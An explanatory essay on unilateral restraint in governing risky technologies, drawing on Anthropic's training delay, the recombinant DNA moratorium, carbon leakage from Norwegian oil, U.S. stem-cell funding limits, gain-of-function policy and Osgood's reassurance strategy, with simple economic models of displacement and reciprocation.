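# Unilateral Restraint by a Single Powerful Actor as a Way of Governing Risky Technology

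## What it means for one actor to hold back

Unilateral restraint is one actor's decision to limit or give up a risky activity when no agreement or law binds others to do the same. President Richard Nixon showed such restraint in 1969, when he gave up the United States' biological weapons before any treaty required it. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, also held back on 30 November 2026, when it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment (the match between what a model does and what people intend). No law required the delay, and Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said that no particular incident had prompted it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, a report by the Associated Press.

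Unilateral restraint matters because many dangerous activities have no single authority over everyone involved. There is no world government, and AI companies in America and China answer to different regulators. If one party is large enough, or far enough ahead, its decision to hold back may be the quickest check on the danger. It may also achieve nothing, or let someone less careful take the lead. The outcome depends on who else takes part and how their separate choices combine into one risk.

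A shared risky activity is carried out by several parties and can harm all of them as well as outsiders, as when factories in many countries release chemicals that thin the ozone layer. A dominant actor is a state, funder or company whose share of the activity, technical lead or control of a needed input lets it change the total risk by its choice alone. The United States held that position in climate policy. In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett judged that because the United States had stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, the treaty would not materially lower concentrations of these gases in the air.

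Discretion is the actor's freedom to start, define, loosen or end its restraint on its own judgement. Anthropic has a great deal of it. Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the security and alignment work counts as done.

### Treaties, rules, pacts and force

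States join treaties voluntarily, but once they join, they owe their restraint to the other members. In Barrett's example, the United States and Canada, which share the Great Lakes, can agree that each will cut its pollution if and only if the other does. Each can believe the other's threat to resume polluting, since neither would want to cut alone. Regulation does not require consent. A government can order an industry to pollute less, whatever the industry thinks of the risk. Coercion puts the burden entirely on someone else. The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 stopped another state's conduct without restricting its own.

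A pact among peers is harder to distinguish from lone restraint, because it too can be voluntary and carry no penalty. The classic case concerns recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight other American biologists asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new combinations of antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Researchers did this work in *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut, and the biologists feared that the new elements might spread. They conceded that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and that the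 deferral would sacrifice some worthwhile science.

Many scientists protested the moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It was a stopgap until an international conference at Asilomar, California, could discuss the hazards in February 1975. The moratorium was effective because everyone joined. Abstention by the eleven signatories alone would have done little, since several other groups were planning similar work. If the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of biology, had simply refused grants for such experiments, with no promise from any laboratory abroad, that would have been unilateral restraint by a dominant actor.

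An actor can also hold back alone after signing a pact. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The economist Li Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord sets no penalties and does not address how fast the companies develop their models. A signatory that slows down is therefore still acting alone.

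The difference between pausing alone and pausing by agreement has some practical importance under American competition law. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), a laboratory that pauses without any express or implied agreement is unlikely to meet the legal test for a conspiracy, while a pause that competitors coordinate may look like an agreement to restrict output. A company that wants its rivals to slow down therefore runs less legal risk by pausing first than by arranging a joint pause with them.

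### Forms of restraint and sources of power

The simplest form of restraint is to do less, as when a country burns less coal or an AI company gives a smaller share of its chips to building stronger models. An actor can also delay, as Anthropic did in November, or withhold something it has already made. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. An actor may also keep a technology but refuse to use it in a particular way. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even though some nuclear powers have fought countries that had none. An actor may also refuse to provide money or supplies, as when a research funder turns down a class of experiments or a manufacturer declines to sell a specialised machine. This comes close to coercion because it is aimed at other people's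 conduct, but it still counts as restraint as long as those people are free to look elsewhere.

A company that withholds a finished model can still use it internally, but the model could also be stolen, while a company that has not trained the model has neither that benefit nor that risk.

Whether one actor's restraint affects anyone else depends on its position and resources. If it accounts for a large share of the activity, its abstention substantially reduces the total. A lead, the time by which the most advanced developer is ahead of the next one, gives it some control over when a new capability arrives. Leads in AI are short. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. An actor that controls an input, such as grants or a scarce component, can influence activities it doesn't take part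 in directly. A prestigious actor can lead others to follow its example. Berg's committee could neither fund nor punish anyone, but it had the endorsement of the National Research Council's Assembly of Life Sciences, and its members included James Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA. A powerful actor's example can also discourage restraint. After the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, Australia stayed out as well, and Canada joined only after some hesitation.

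### The collective action problem

An actor that holds back gives something up, and everyone benefits. In *numbers, not adjectives*, the Cambridge physicist David MacKay illustrates this difficulty with a game. Ten players have 100 euros each. Each puts as much as they like into a pot, the pot doubles, and the players divide it evenly, regardless of how much each put in. Putting money in represents holding back.

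If all ten pay in everything, the pot grows from 1,000 to 2,000 euros and each player goes home with 200. But a euro in the pot returns only 20 cents to the player who put it there, so each does better by keeping his money. If all reason this way, each goes home with 100. If one player pays in everything while the other nine keep their money, the pot grows to 200 euros. The lone contributor ends with 20 euros and each of the others with 120. His contribution makes the group 100 euros richer but leaves him 80 euros poorer. The others are free-riding, which means they enjoy a benefit they did not pay for.

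Within a country, the state can tax the nine, but nobody can tax countries. Barrett therefore argues that international public goods (benefits that nobody can be kept from enjoying, and that one party's enjoyment does not use up) have to be supplied voluntarily. Sometimes one party gains enough to act alone. If MacKay's rules gave one player 60 percent of the pot, each euro she paid in would bring her 1.20, and she would contribute everything whatever the others did. For a good that is either supplied or not, Barrett writes the condition as B₁ > C, where B₁ is the benefit to the party that gains most and C is the whole cost. The United States met this condition with the polio vaccine, which Americans developed for their own use and the whole world then used. A dominant actor may not meet it, however, because its choice can change the total risk a good deal while most of the harm it prevents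 would have fallen on other people.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic revised the policy on 24 February 2026, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies the collective action problem as the company's main justification. In the new text, Anthropic argues that no single developer's conduct determines how great the danger of an AI catastrophe is. The company needed nobody's permission to make the change, and *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who worked on the policy, acknowledges that Anthropic had always been able to revise it.

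*Who Can Say No?* (2026) concludes that a company that stops alone could throw away years of work and fall behind without making anyone safer. This is true of only some shared risks.

### How separate choices make one risk

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, classified public goods by whether the common result depends on the sum of all contributions, the smallest of them (the weakest link) or the largest (the best shot). Barrett applies the same three rules to relations between states. In a later book he adds a class he calls mutual restraint, in which countries provide the good by not doing something. AI Impacts (2016), a research group's website, reproduces his examples, which include the non-use of nuclear weapons and bans on nuclear testing. The term refers to what the parties must do, but how much one party achieves by holding back alone still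 depends on which of Hirshleifer's rules applies.

The harm from greenhouse gases depends on total emissions. Suppose that five countries emit 100 units a year, one of them 40 units and the other four 15 each. If the largest emitter halves its emissions, the total falls to 80, provided that no other country takes up some of the activity it gives up (displacement). If one of the smaller emitters does the same, the total falls only to 92.5. Without displacement, restraint by any one country lowers the total, and the effect of the same percentage cut is proportional to the country's emissions.

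Self-interest will lead the large country to make only some of the cuts that would benefit the world. Suppose each unit it cuts prevents 10 million dollars of harm worldwide, 3 million of that at home, and that the first unit costs half a million dollars to cut, with each further unit costing half a million more than the last. The country gains from cutting the first five units, breaks even on the sixth and loses on the seventh, while the world as a whole would benefit from cuts up to the twentieth. Barrett expects this pattern generally. He reasons that the first reductions are nearly free, so countries make some of them unprompted and then stop too soon.

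Under the weakest-link rule, the least careful party determines the outcome. Hirshleifer imagined a low island, Anarchia, where each resident builds a stretch of dyke and the sea comes in over the lowest. If the dykes are three, three and one metres high, everyone has one metre of protection. Raising a three-metre dyke to five would waste money, but raising the one-metre dyke to three would triple the whole island's protection. Barrett's examples are disease eradication, which fails if a single country does not eliminate the disease, and drug resistance, which can arise from bad prescribing in one country and then spread everywhere. A large party has no special power in such cases, because the outcome depends on the last holdout.

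A careful actor may still lead others to follow. *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, by Brooks, reproduces Hirshleifer and Hirshleifer's two-player version of the weakest-link game, in which contributing costs 1 and each player receives 2 only if both contribute. A player who contributes alone loses 1. But once one player has contributed, the other gains 1 by joining and nothing by staying out, and so has reason to join. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the theory on people who moved one after another. As the theory predicted, free-riding was least under the weakest-link rule and greatest under the best-shot rule.

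Brooks objects to the island analogy because a nervous resident could build a dyke around his own land, including the inland side, and stop caring what his neighbour does. The objection is fair, and it applies to real cases. Barrett expects governments that fear a bioterrorist attack to spend too little on preventing one anywhere and more on stockpiling vaccines at home. An actor that can protect itself in this way has less reason to set an example.

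A dangerous invention follows the best-shot rule, since one developer's success is enough to create it. Hirshleifer found that best-shot goods suffer most from free-riding, because everyone can wait for somebody else to do the work. Such waiting would be welcome with a dangerous invention, but developers hurry because the inventor keeps the gains and shares the harm with others. Suppose three developers are 10, 14 and 20 months from the invention. If the leader gives up, the second developer produces it in month 14. If the leader slows by three months, it arrives in month 13, and the leader still controls how it is made. Slowing by more than four months adds no further delay and only lets the second developer get there first. Restraint by the third developer alone changes nothing. Preventing the invention altogether is a weakest-link problem, because every developer would have to stop.

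Slowing down also shrinks the lead. After a three-month slowdown, the leader in this example is one month ahead instead of four. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of AI restraint between governments, also derives that a slowdown that preserves a leader's position still shortens the time its follower will later need to catch up.

Frontier AI, the training of models at or near the most capable level yet reached, does not fit any one of these rules. In Gan's model of three companies, each company's research adds to a common hazard, a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all of them have, and the earliest to finish has the best chance of the commercial prize. Gan follows them from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing, they cover the distance in 18 months with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under a common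 limit on research they take 69 months, and the probability is 4.1 percent. If one company alone adopts the limit, its rivals slow down somewhat but not to the same pace, and the risk falls by much less than it would if the limit bound all three. The inputs are an illustrative scenario, not estimates of the actual danger. Even so, the lone company's restraint does lower the risk in the model, contrary to the verdict of *Who Can Say No?*

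One actor's restraint can lower a shared risk in three ways. It can reduce the total directly, as when a large emitter cuts its emissions. It can lead others to hold back too, though they may not. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose capabilities run ahead of safety, and finds that a firm may pause because its rival also wants to avoid disaster, but that under other conditions both firms race. Restraint can also gain time, up to the length of the actor's lead.

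## How much of the withheld activity others take over

When a country closes an oil field, the price of oil rises a little, which makes it profitable for other producers to pump more. When a government refuses a grant, a company or a foundation may pay for the same experiment. The extent of this displacement largely determines how much one actor's restraint achieves.

Suppose an actor withholds an amount D of an activity and others replace a fraction k of it, called the displacement. The total then falls by (1 − k)D. If the actor withholds 100 units and others replace 30 percent of them, the total falls by 70. If others replace everything, k is 1 and the total stays the same. The displacement can exceed 1, if others respond by adding more than the actor withheld, and it is negative if they cut back too.

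This sum treats every unit as equally dangerous, which is often wrong. If each unit of the actor's own activity carries a hazard h and each unit of the replacement a hazard g, the actor removes hD of risk and the replacement adds gkD. The net reduction is D(h − kg), which is positive only if k is below h/g.

In the earlier example, the actor withholds 100 units with a hazard of 1 each, and others replace 30 percent of them. If the replacement is twice as hazardous, it adds 60 and the risk falls by 40. If it is four times as hazardous, it adds 120 and the risk rises by 20. Restraint reduces risk only if displacement is below 50 percent in the first case and below 25 percent in the second.

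Stopping can therefore do harm at a lower level of displacement for a laboratory with an excellent safety record than for a careless one. A careless laboratory lowers the risk by stopping even if others take over all its work, as long as they are more careful. The same arithmetic underlies the replaceability argument, which claims that holding back is pointless or harmful because someone else, perhaps less careful, will act instead. Restraint does harm when k is above h/g, so claiming that it will do harm requires an estimate of both k and h/g.

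Displacement also makes restraint more expensive. If withholding a unit costs the actor c, and others replace a share k of what it withholds, then each unit of net reduction costs c/(1 − k). This is twice c when displacement is 50 percent and five times c when it is 80 percent.

### Why other countries may emit more

The best-known case against cutting pollution alone comes from the Norwegian economist Michael Hoel. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, considered a country that cuts its emissions by more than its own interest would justify, perhaps to set a good example. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, restates the model. Each country i chooses its own reduction qᵢ but benefits from the total reduction q, so its net benefit is

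B(q) − C(qᵢ).

Each additional unit of total reduction (q) brings less benefit than the last, and each additional unit of a country's own reduction (qᵢ) costs it more. A country that considers only itself cuts until its benefit from one more unit equals its cost, B′(q) = C′(qᵢ).

Suppose that one country cuts more than this. The total reduction rises, so one more unit is worth less to the other countries while their costs stay the same, and they cut less. The slope of each country's response to the reductions of the rest is B″/(C″ − B″), which lies between −1 and 0. With two countries, an extra unit of reduction by one lowers the other's reduction by a fraction k of a unit. This fraction is large when the marginal benefits of reduction fall quickly and small when marginal costs rise steeply.

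Suppose two countries, X and Y, each get a benefit of 30q − q²/2 from a total reduction of q, and each bears a cost of qᵢ²/2 for its own reduction qᵢ. If each considers only its own net benefit, each cuts 10 units, for a total of 20, and has a net benefit of 350. If X cuts 16 instead, Y does best by cutting 7. The total rises only to 23, because Y has cancelled half of X's six extra units. X's net benefit falls to 297.5 and Y's rises to 401. Their combined net benefit falls slightly, from 700 to 698.5, because X has made expensive cuts while Y has dropped cheaper ones.

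Negotiation can make this disappointing result harmful, because each country compares a proposed treaty with what it would have if the talks failed. Suppose the proposal is that both cut 12 units, for a total of 24, which would leave each country with 360. If neither has acted alone, both gain 10 by signing. But if Y knows that X will cut 16 whatever happens, Y would have 401 without a treaty, so it refuses to sign. The total cut stays at 23, so X's cut has left emissions one unit higher than they would have been under the treaty.

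X and Y could still agree on an unequal treaty. If X cut 16.3 units and Y cut 8, both would do a little better than without a treaty, and the total cut would reach 24.3. So whether X's generosity backfires depends on how unequal a treaty X will accept. Hoel concluded that a unilateral cut lowers total emissions by less than the cut itself, and may even raise them. He doubted that an environmental group would be wise to push its government into cutting alone.

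The result rests on two assumptions. The first is that Y learns nothing from what X does. Brandt drops this assumption and supposes that the two countries have similar costs and that X has discovered that cutting emissions is cheap. X's cut is then evidence that Y's costs are low too, so Y may cut more. The second assumption is that each further cut brings less benefit than the last. If every tonne does the same damage whatever the total, B″ is zero, the slope is zero, and Y has no reason to respond to X's cut. One country's cut changes the damage from the next tonne of carbon dioxide very little, so the free-riding Hoel describes may be weak in climate policy even without a treaty.

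Other countries can react to one country's restraint for reasons unrelated to how much they value a stable climate. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, split a country's response into free-riding, an income effect and carbon leakage, in which changes in trade and prices shift emissions to other countries. Leakage is usually the main worry when a country leaves oil in the ground.

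### Oil left in the ground

Oil that one producer withholds raises the world price until supply and demand match again. Part of the adjustment comes from other producers who pump more, and part from customers who use less. If a 1 percent rise in price increases others' supply by s percent and reduces demand by d percent, then for a small producer the replaced share is roughly

k = s / (s + d).

The elasticity of supply is s, and the elasticity of demand, expressed as a positive number, is d. When they are equal, others replace half of what the producer withholds. When supply is twice as elastic as demand, others replace two thirds.

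*Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country* (Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues, 2014) estimates how much of a cut in Norway's oil production other producers would replace. Norway pumps about 2 percent of the world's oil and burns less than 0.3 percent of it. Burning the fuels it extracts releases about ten times as much carbon dioxide as the country emits. Drawing on published estimates, the study assumes that a 1 percent change in price eventually changes both oil demand and the supply from producers outside OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting states, by about 0.5 percent. It treats OPEC as a single producer that sets its output to maximize profit. The model also allows some oil users to switch to coal and gas, and counts emissions from both extraction and burning.

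For every tonne of carbon that Norway withholds, other oil producers supply about 0.55 tonnes, or 0.51 if OPEC's members compete like everyone else. Higher oil prices also push some users to coal and gas, which adds about 0.09 tonnes. Once emissions from extraction are included, global emissions fall by 0.35 to 0.38 tonnes for each tonne withheld.

Changing the assumptions moves that figure a good deal:

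| Assumption about the oil market | Net fall in world emissions per tonne withheld | Share of the cut that is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Demand twice as responsive as supply | 0.53 | 47% |
| OPEC keeps its output fixed | 0.49 | 51% |
| OPEC's members compete | 0.38 | 62% |
| OPEC maximises its income (main case) | 0.35 | 65% |
| Supply twice as responsive as demand | 0.20 | 80% |
| OPEC holds the price constant | about 0 | about 100% |

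The elasticities are the weakest part of the calculation. In some of the estimates that Fæhn and colleagues reviewed, the long-run response of demand is only about 0.2. With a supply response of 0.5, the formula above gives displacement of 71 percent in the oil market alone, before anyone switches to coal. Restraint would achieve nothing only if OPEC defended a particular price by replacing every missing barrel. OPEC might do so for a while, but it would give up the extra income from a higher price.

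For Norwegian oil, the ratio h/g is about 0.94. Extracting a thousand tonnes of oil emits an estimated 90 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in Norway and 300 tonnes among other producers outside OPEC, whose extra barrels may come from sources such as Canada's oil sands. Burning the oil emits another 3,070 tonnes wherever it came from, which brings the totals to 3,160 and 3,370 tonnes. Norwegian restraint would therefore increase emissions only if others replaced more than 94 percent of the withheld oil. Defenders of Norwegian production are right that its extraction is cleaner, but extraction accounts for only a small part of the emissions.

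Fæhn and colleagues recommend that Norway make most of its contribution to cutting global emissions by producing less oil, even though displacement offsets two thirds of the reduction. If Norway cut its own consumption instead, only about a third of each tonne would leak away. But the next cuts to consumption are expensive, mostly in transport, while the least profitable oil fields earn little. To cut global emissions by 5 million tonnes, the cheapest plan would have Norway forgo oil profits of up to about 119 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide and spend up to about 227 dollars per tonne on reducing consumption. After displacement, both limits come to 336 dollars per tonne actually removed. The plan gets about two thirds of the target from oil and lowers Norwegian oil production by about 3 percent. Relying on consumption alone would more than double the cost.

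The first part of the oil cut would have saved money. Some of the nine ageing Norwegian fields that the economists studied for 2009 to 2011 were producing oil at a loss, and closing them would have removed about 0.7 million tonnes from the market.

The advice does not apply to every producer. When a production cut raises the oil price, an exporter like Norway earns more on each barrel it still sells, but an importer has to pay more. Fæhn and colleagues cite a 1995 study of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that together imported more oil than they exported. The study concluded that these countries would do best to subsidise oil production, because their loss from more expensive imports outweighed the effect of leakage.

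An actor can also try to lower k. The economist Bård Harstad proposed in 2012 that countries worried about the climate should buy the foreign deposits that are only just worth exploiting and leave them unexploited. Those deposits would otherwise replace the withheld fuel, so in theory leakage disappears. Fæhn and colleagues agree that the result is promising but expect trouble in practice, since an owner may know more than the buyer about what a deposit is worth, and a bargain may fail or leave gaps. Announcing cuts in advance may also help. Hagem and Storrøsten (2019), in *Supply- versus Demand-Side Policies in the Presence of Carbon Leakage*, found that if a group of countries credibly announces future cuts in supply, emissions elsewhere come later. A producer that expects higher prices later has a reason to keep some oil until then.

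### Gatekeepers and the stem-cell limits

Oil is easy to replace because many countries have it and buyers hardly care where it comes from. At the other extreme is a gatekeeper, an actor that controls something the activity needs and that others cannot easily supply. In the formula for oil, a gatekeeper's competitors have an s close to zero. If a gatekeeper refuses to supply, it can expect most of the activity to stop, at least until somebody builds a substitute.

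A public research funder such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH) can restrict research by withholding grants, which most academic laboratories depend on, but others can fund the work instead. The American limits on federal funding for embryonic stem-cell research from 2001 to 2009 are the best-measured test of how long such a restriction holds.

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, and scientists obtain them by destroying early human embryos. In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated the first human ones. The biotechnology company Geron funded part of his work, since Congress had barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal grants for research on existing cell lines but refused them for making or studying new ones. He did not restrict private, state or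 local funding. Bush objected to destroying embryos on moral grounds, not because he feared accidents, so the case provides much evidence about k but none about h or g.

The restriction was looser than opponents often suggested, but it still made research harder. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved lines, which made them a poor basis for treatments. A scientist who wanted to study new lines with private money and approved lines with federal money had to keep two physically and organisationally separate laboratories.

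In the first count of results, *An international gap in human ES cell research*, Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006) found 132 articles published between November 1998 and the end of 2004 that had used or produced human embryonic stem cells. After 2002, American publications fell significantly behind those from elsewhere. The same data give some reason to doubt that the rule on new lines caused the gap. Only 14 percent of the articles described lines that the NIH had not approved, and more than two thirds used lines from Wisconsin. American and foreign institutions were entering the field at similar rates, and American papers appeared on average in more influential journals. A count also cannot show how many papers Americans would have published without the policy.

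Furman, Murray and Stern tried to answer that question in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012). They counted the citations that 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells received each year from American and foreign scientists, treating a citation as a sign of follow-on research. They did the same for 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that had emerged at about the same time and that the Bush policy did not cover. They used the change in the American position in RNA interference to estimate how it would have changed in stem cells without the policy.

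On this measure, American stem-cell research was 59 percent below the expected level in 2002 and 2003, and 29 percent below from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 Furman and colleagues could no longer distinguish the American level from the foreign one. Elite universities recovered almost completely, while other American institutions recovered only in part. Rich universities managed by raising private money. Harvard, for example, set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 that had collected about 50 million dollars from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign partners fell in 2001 and showed no effect after that.

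Output fell by about half in 2001, too soon for a policy announced in August to have been the main cause. Furman and colleagues attribute part of the effect to uncertainty after the disputed presidential election of 2000, when the NIH had invited proposals and then made no grants. The percentages also measure American work relative to foreign work. If foreign laboratories expanded because Americans had hesitated, as may well have happened, the gap would widen by more than the American loss. The policy scholar Aaron Levine, in an account from Georgia Tech, suggested that China and Singapore concentrated on embryonic stem cells partly because the United States was moving so tentatively.

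Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant overall effect. They compared the American share of all 1,847 publications on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010 with the share in neighbouring fields. Americans contributed to 34 percent of the papers on human embryonic stem cells, 34 percent of those on RNA interference and 29 percent of those on other stem cells. The two findings can be reconciled because the field was tiny when the limits were most restrictive, with 42 papers worldwide in its first five years, so a severe early shortfall barely affects a count that runs to 2010. Displacement (k) was low for two or three years and then approached 1.

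Vakili and colleagues give much of the credit to the states. Five of them, including California, Massachusetts and New Jersey, began to fund the research in 2005 and 2006, and two more followed. The states provided 250 million dollars in 2007, almost three times the 88 million that the NIH spent on human embryonic stem cells in the 2008 financial year. California committed the most, 3 billion dollars of public money, which Science 2.0's *The academic biomedical workforce is aging and it will affect academic funding* portrays as a rushed reaction to a ban that never existed. The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argued that the federal limits had increased stem-cell funding worldwide by mobilising states, companies and philanthropists. If so, k in dollars was greater than 1.

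The state money cannot explain the start of the recovery, however, because American research began to recover in 2004 and New Jersey made the first state research grants in December 2005. Court challenges to the largest state programme continued in 2006, and as late as 2007 only a small part of the approved money had reached laboratories. Private donors and foreign partners seem to have filled the gap first. State funding came later and concentrated research in the states that provided it. Output in those states and in the others followed similar paths until about 2007 and then diverged sharply. California alone accounted for 30 percent of American publications.

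The policy did have some effect on the work it targeted. Vakili and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Moon and Cho, who found that American scientists did about 6 percent less work on deriving new cell lines than on the rest of the field. Legal restrictions had a much larger effect. Countries such as Germany, Japan and Italy, whose laws or customs constrained the research itself, produced 28 percent of the papers on other stem cells but only 11 percent of those on human embryonic stem cells. The work could still move to countries with permissive rules, which produced 43 percent of the papers on other stem cells and 54 percent of those on embryonic ones.

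The world's largest funder delayed a field at home for a few years and changed who did the work. Conditions favored displacement because scientists were enthusiastic and mostly disagreed with the policy, patients wanted cures, companies hoped for profits, and the experiments did not need rare facilities.

### Gain-of-function research

Fewer actors are eager to do experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The controversial kind makes a virus spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape a vaccine, usually to learn what natural viruses might do. Supporters say it helps the world prepare for pandemics, while critics fear that an accident could start one.

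The American government has stopped paying for such work twice. From October 2014 to December 2017 it paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily spread among them through the air. It asked scientists already doing such work, including those with private funding, to stop voluntarily. Officials ended the pause when the health department adopted a system for reviewing proposals individually.

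The present restriction is broader, covering any biological agent rather than only three kinds of virus. President Donald Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025 through Executive Order 14292, and a permanent policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), followed on 20 July 2026. The policy bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes and could have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment, a change in the species an agent can infect, and the revival of an extinct agent. Research that might produce such an outcome can be funded only after an independent review body concludes that it does not fall under the ban.

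Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gave mid-November 2026 as the policy's effective date, but the policy allows agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue their own guidance. Whichever date applies, the 2025 funding suspension continues until the agencies have issued that guidance and set up the reviews.

Both restrictions withhold public money but leave private funding largely unrestricted. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that there is no general federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties. One programme controls who may possess, use and transfer listed agents and toxins, but outside it, federal rules generally do not apply to privately funded research. In a footnote to the 2026 policy, the government acknowledges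 that it would need new legislation to stop all American organisations from doing or funding the work.

The 2026 policy uses federal funding to reach more research than the pause did. A university that takes any federal money for the life sciences must now check all its life-sciences research against the definitions, whoever pays for it. Every year, it must also report to its main federal funder any dangerous gain-of-function work that it does with other money. The policy urges the university to prevent that work but does not forbid it. For a laboratory with no federal money, the policy strongly encourages equivalent oversight but does not require it, and warns that a laboratory without such oversight may have a harder time getting federal grants and contracts later. That warning matters to a young company that hopes for a government contract, but little to a wealthy private institute that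 has never wanted one.

Displacement is probably lower here than it was for stem cells. Few investors expect to profit from a more transmissible influenza virus, no state has an obvious reason to launch a programme, and the work needs high-containment laboratories that take years to build. But the seven outcomes also cover experiments with commercial uses, such as changing the host range of a virus, and private money is easier to find for those. The policy also deliberately allows purely computational research, including the design of new forms of biological agents, unless a foreign entity on the government's list of concerns is involved. A scientist who loses a grant for laboratory work can therefore move part of the project to a computer.

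For pathogens the ratio h/g may matter more than k. For oil the replacement was about as harmful as the original, but laboratories differ greatly in how well they contain what they make. If others take over a quarter of the work in laboratories where an escape is four times as likely, the benefit disappears. This is a particular problem abroad. The policy bars federal money for any life-sciences research in countries of concern, and allows it in other foreign countries only where the institution meets American safety standards. A foreign laboratory that needs American money therefore has a reason to meet those standards. If it loses the grant and finds another sponsor, it can continue the same experiments without following them.

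## How one side's restraint can lead others to hold back

When one actor holds back, others sometimes respond by cutting back too instead of filling the gap. This response is called reciprocation, and it makes displacement negative. In the earlier example of five countries, the largest emitter gave up 20 units, which lowered the total from 100 to 80. If the other four then cut their emissions by 15 percent, the total falls to 71, so each unit the largest country gave up has lowered the total by 1.45 units.

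Adversaries often fail to hold back out of fear. Each state arms partly because it suspects the other of planning to attack, and a concession may weaken that suspicion. Political scientists call this reassurance. Peers, such as countries that share a sea or companies in one industry, may have no such fear. They wait because nobody wants to be the only one to give something up, and an actor that goes first may change their minds by its example.

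### Osgood's step-by-step scheme

The American psychologist Charles Osgood set out the best-known plan for reassurance in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He saw the arms race as a spiral in which each side's threats provoke equal threats from the other, and he thought the spiral could run in reverse. He called his method Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT.

One side publicly announces what it will do and when, and invites the other to respond with a step of its own. It then carries out the step on schedule, whether or not the other side has promised anything. The step has to be easy for the other side to check, and it must not weaken the first side's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack. The first side keeps taking steps of different kinds for some time, because the other side can easily dismiss a single gesture as a trick. If the other side makes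 a comparable concession, the first side makes a bigger one. If it doesn't, the first side can reverse its steps without major harm to its security, as the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) explains.

Osgood gave examples in a talk to Tocsin, a Harvard disarmament group, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961). The United States could make its early-warning system work in both directions, to show that it did not mean to strike first, or it could withdraw from some foreign bases. Osgood's critics sometimes confused these modest proposals with giving up the bomb. *Unilateral Initiatives*, an essay on the strategy, describes an initiative as a series of steps by one side that covers much less than unilateral disarmament.

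The scheme requires steps that are small enough to be safe yet large enough to convince a suspicious enemy, and it is not obvious that any step can be both. Small gestures may not be convincing, because an enemy that wanted to lull the other side could make them too.

### Why a concession has to be expensive for the wrong kind of state

In a model published in 2000, the political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out when a concession should convince a suspicious observer that a state is trustworthy. A trustworthy state would rather cooperate than exploit the other side's cooperation, and an untrustworthy state would rather exploit it. Neither side knows which kind the other is. An observer can learn something from a state's restraint only if an untrustworthy state would not accept the sacrifice involved.

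In a simplified version, suppose that a state is either trustworthy or untrustworthy, and that the other side will answer any concession it makes with one of its own. Either type gains 4 from the answer, but a trustworthy state loses 2 by making the concession and an untrustworthy one loses 6. Conceding therefore leaves the trustworthy state 2 better off and the untrustworthy one 2 worse off, so only the trustworthy state concedes. An observer who at first put the chance that the state was trustworthy at 30 percent can be certain of it after seeing the concession, and has good reason to reciprocate.

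If the untrustworthy state lost only 3 by conceding, it would concede too, for a net gain of 1. The observer would then still put the chance that a conceding state is trustworthy at 30 percent. If half of the untrustworthy states conceded, that chance would rise to about 46 percent (30 out of every 65 states that concede). For a concession to fully separate the two kinds of state, the loss from conceding therefore has to be below 4 for trustworthy states and above 4 for untrustworthy ones.

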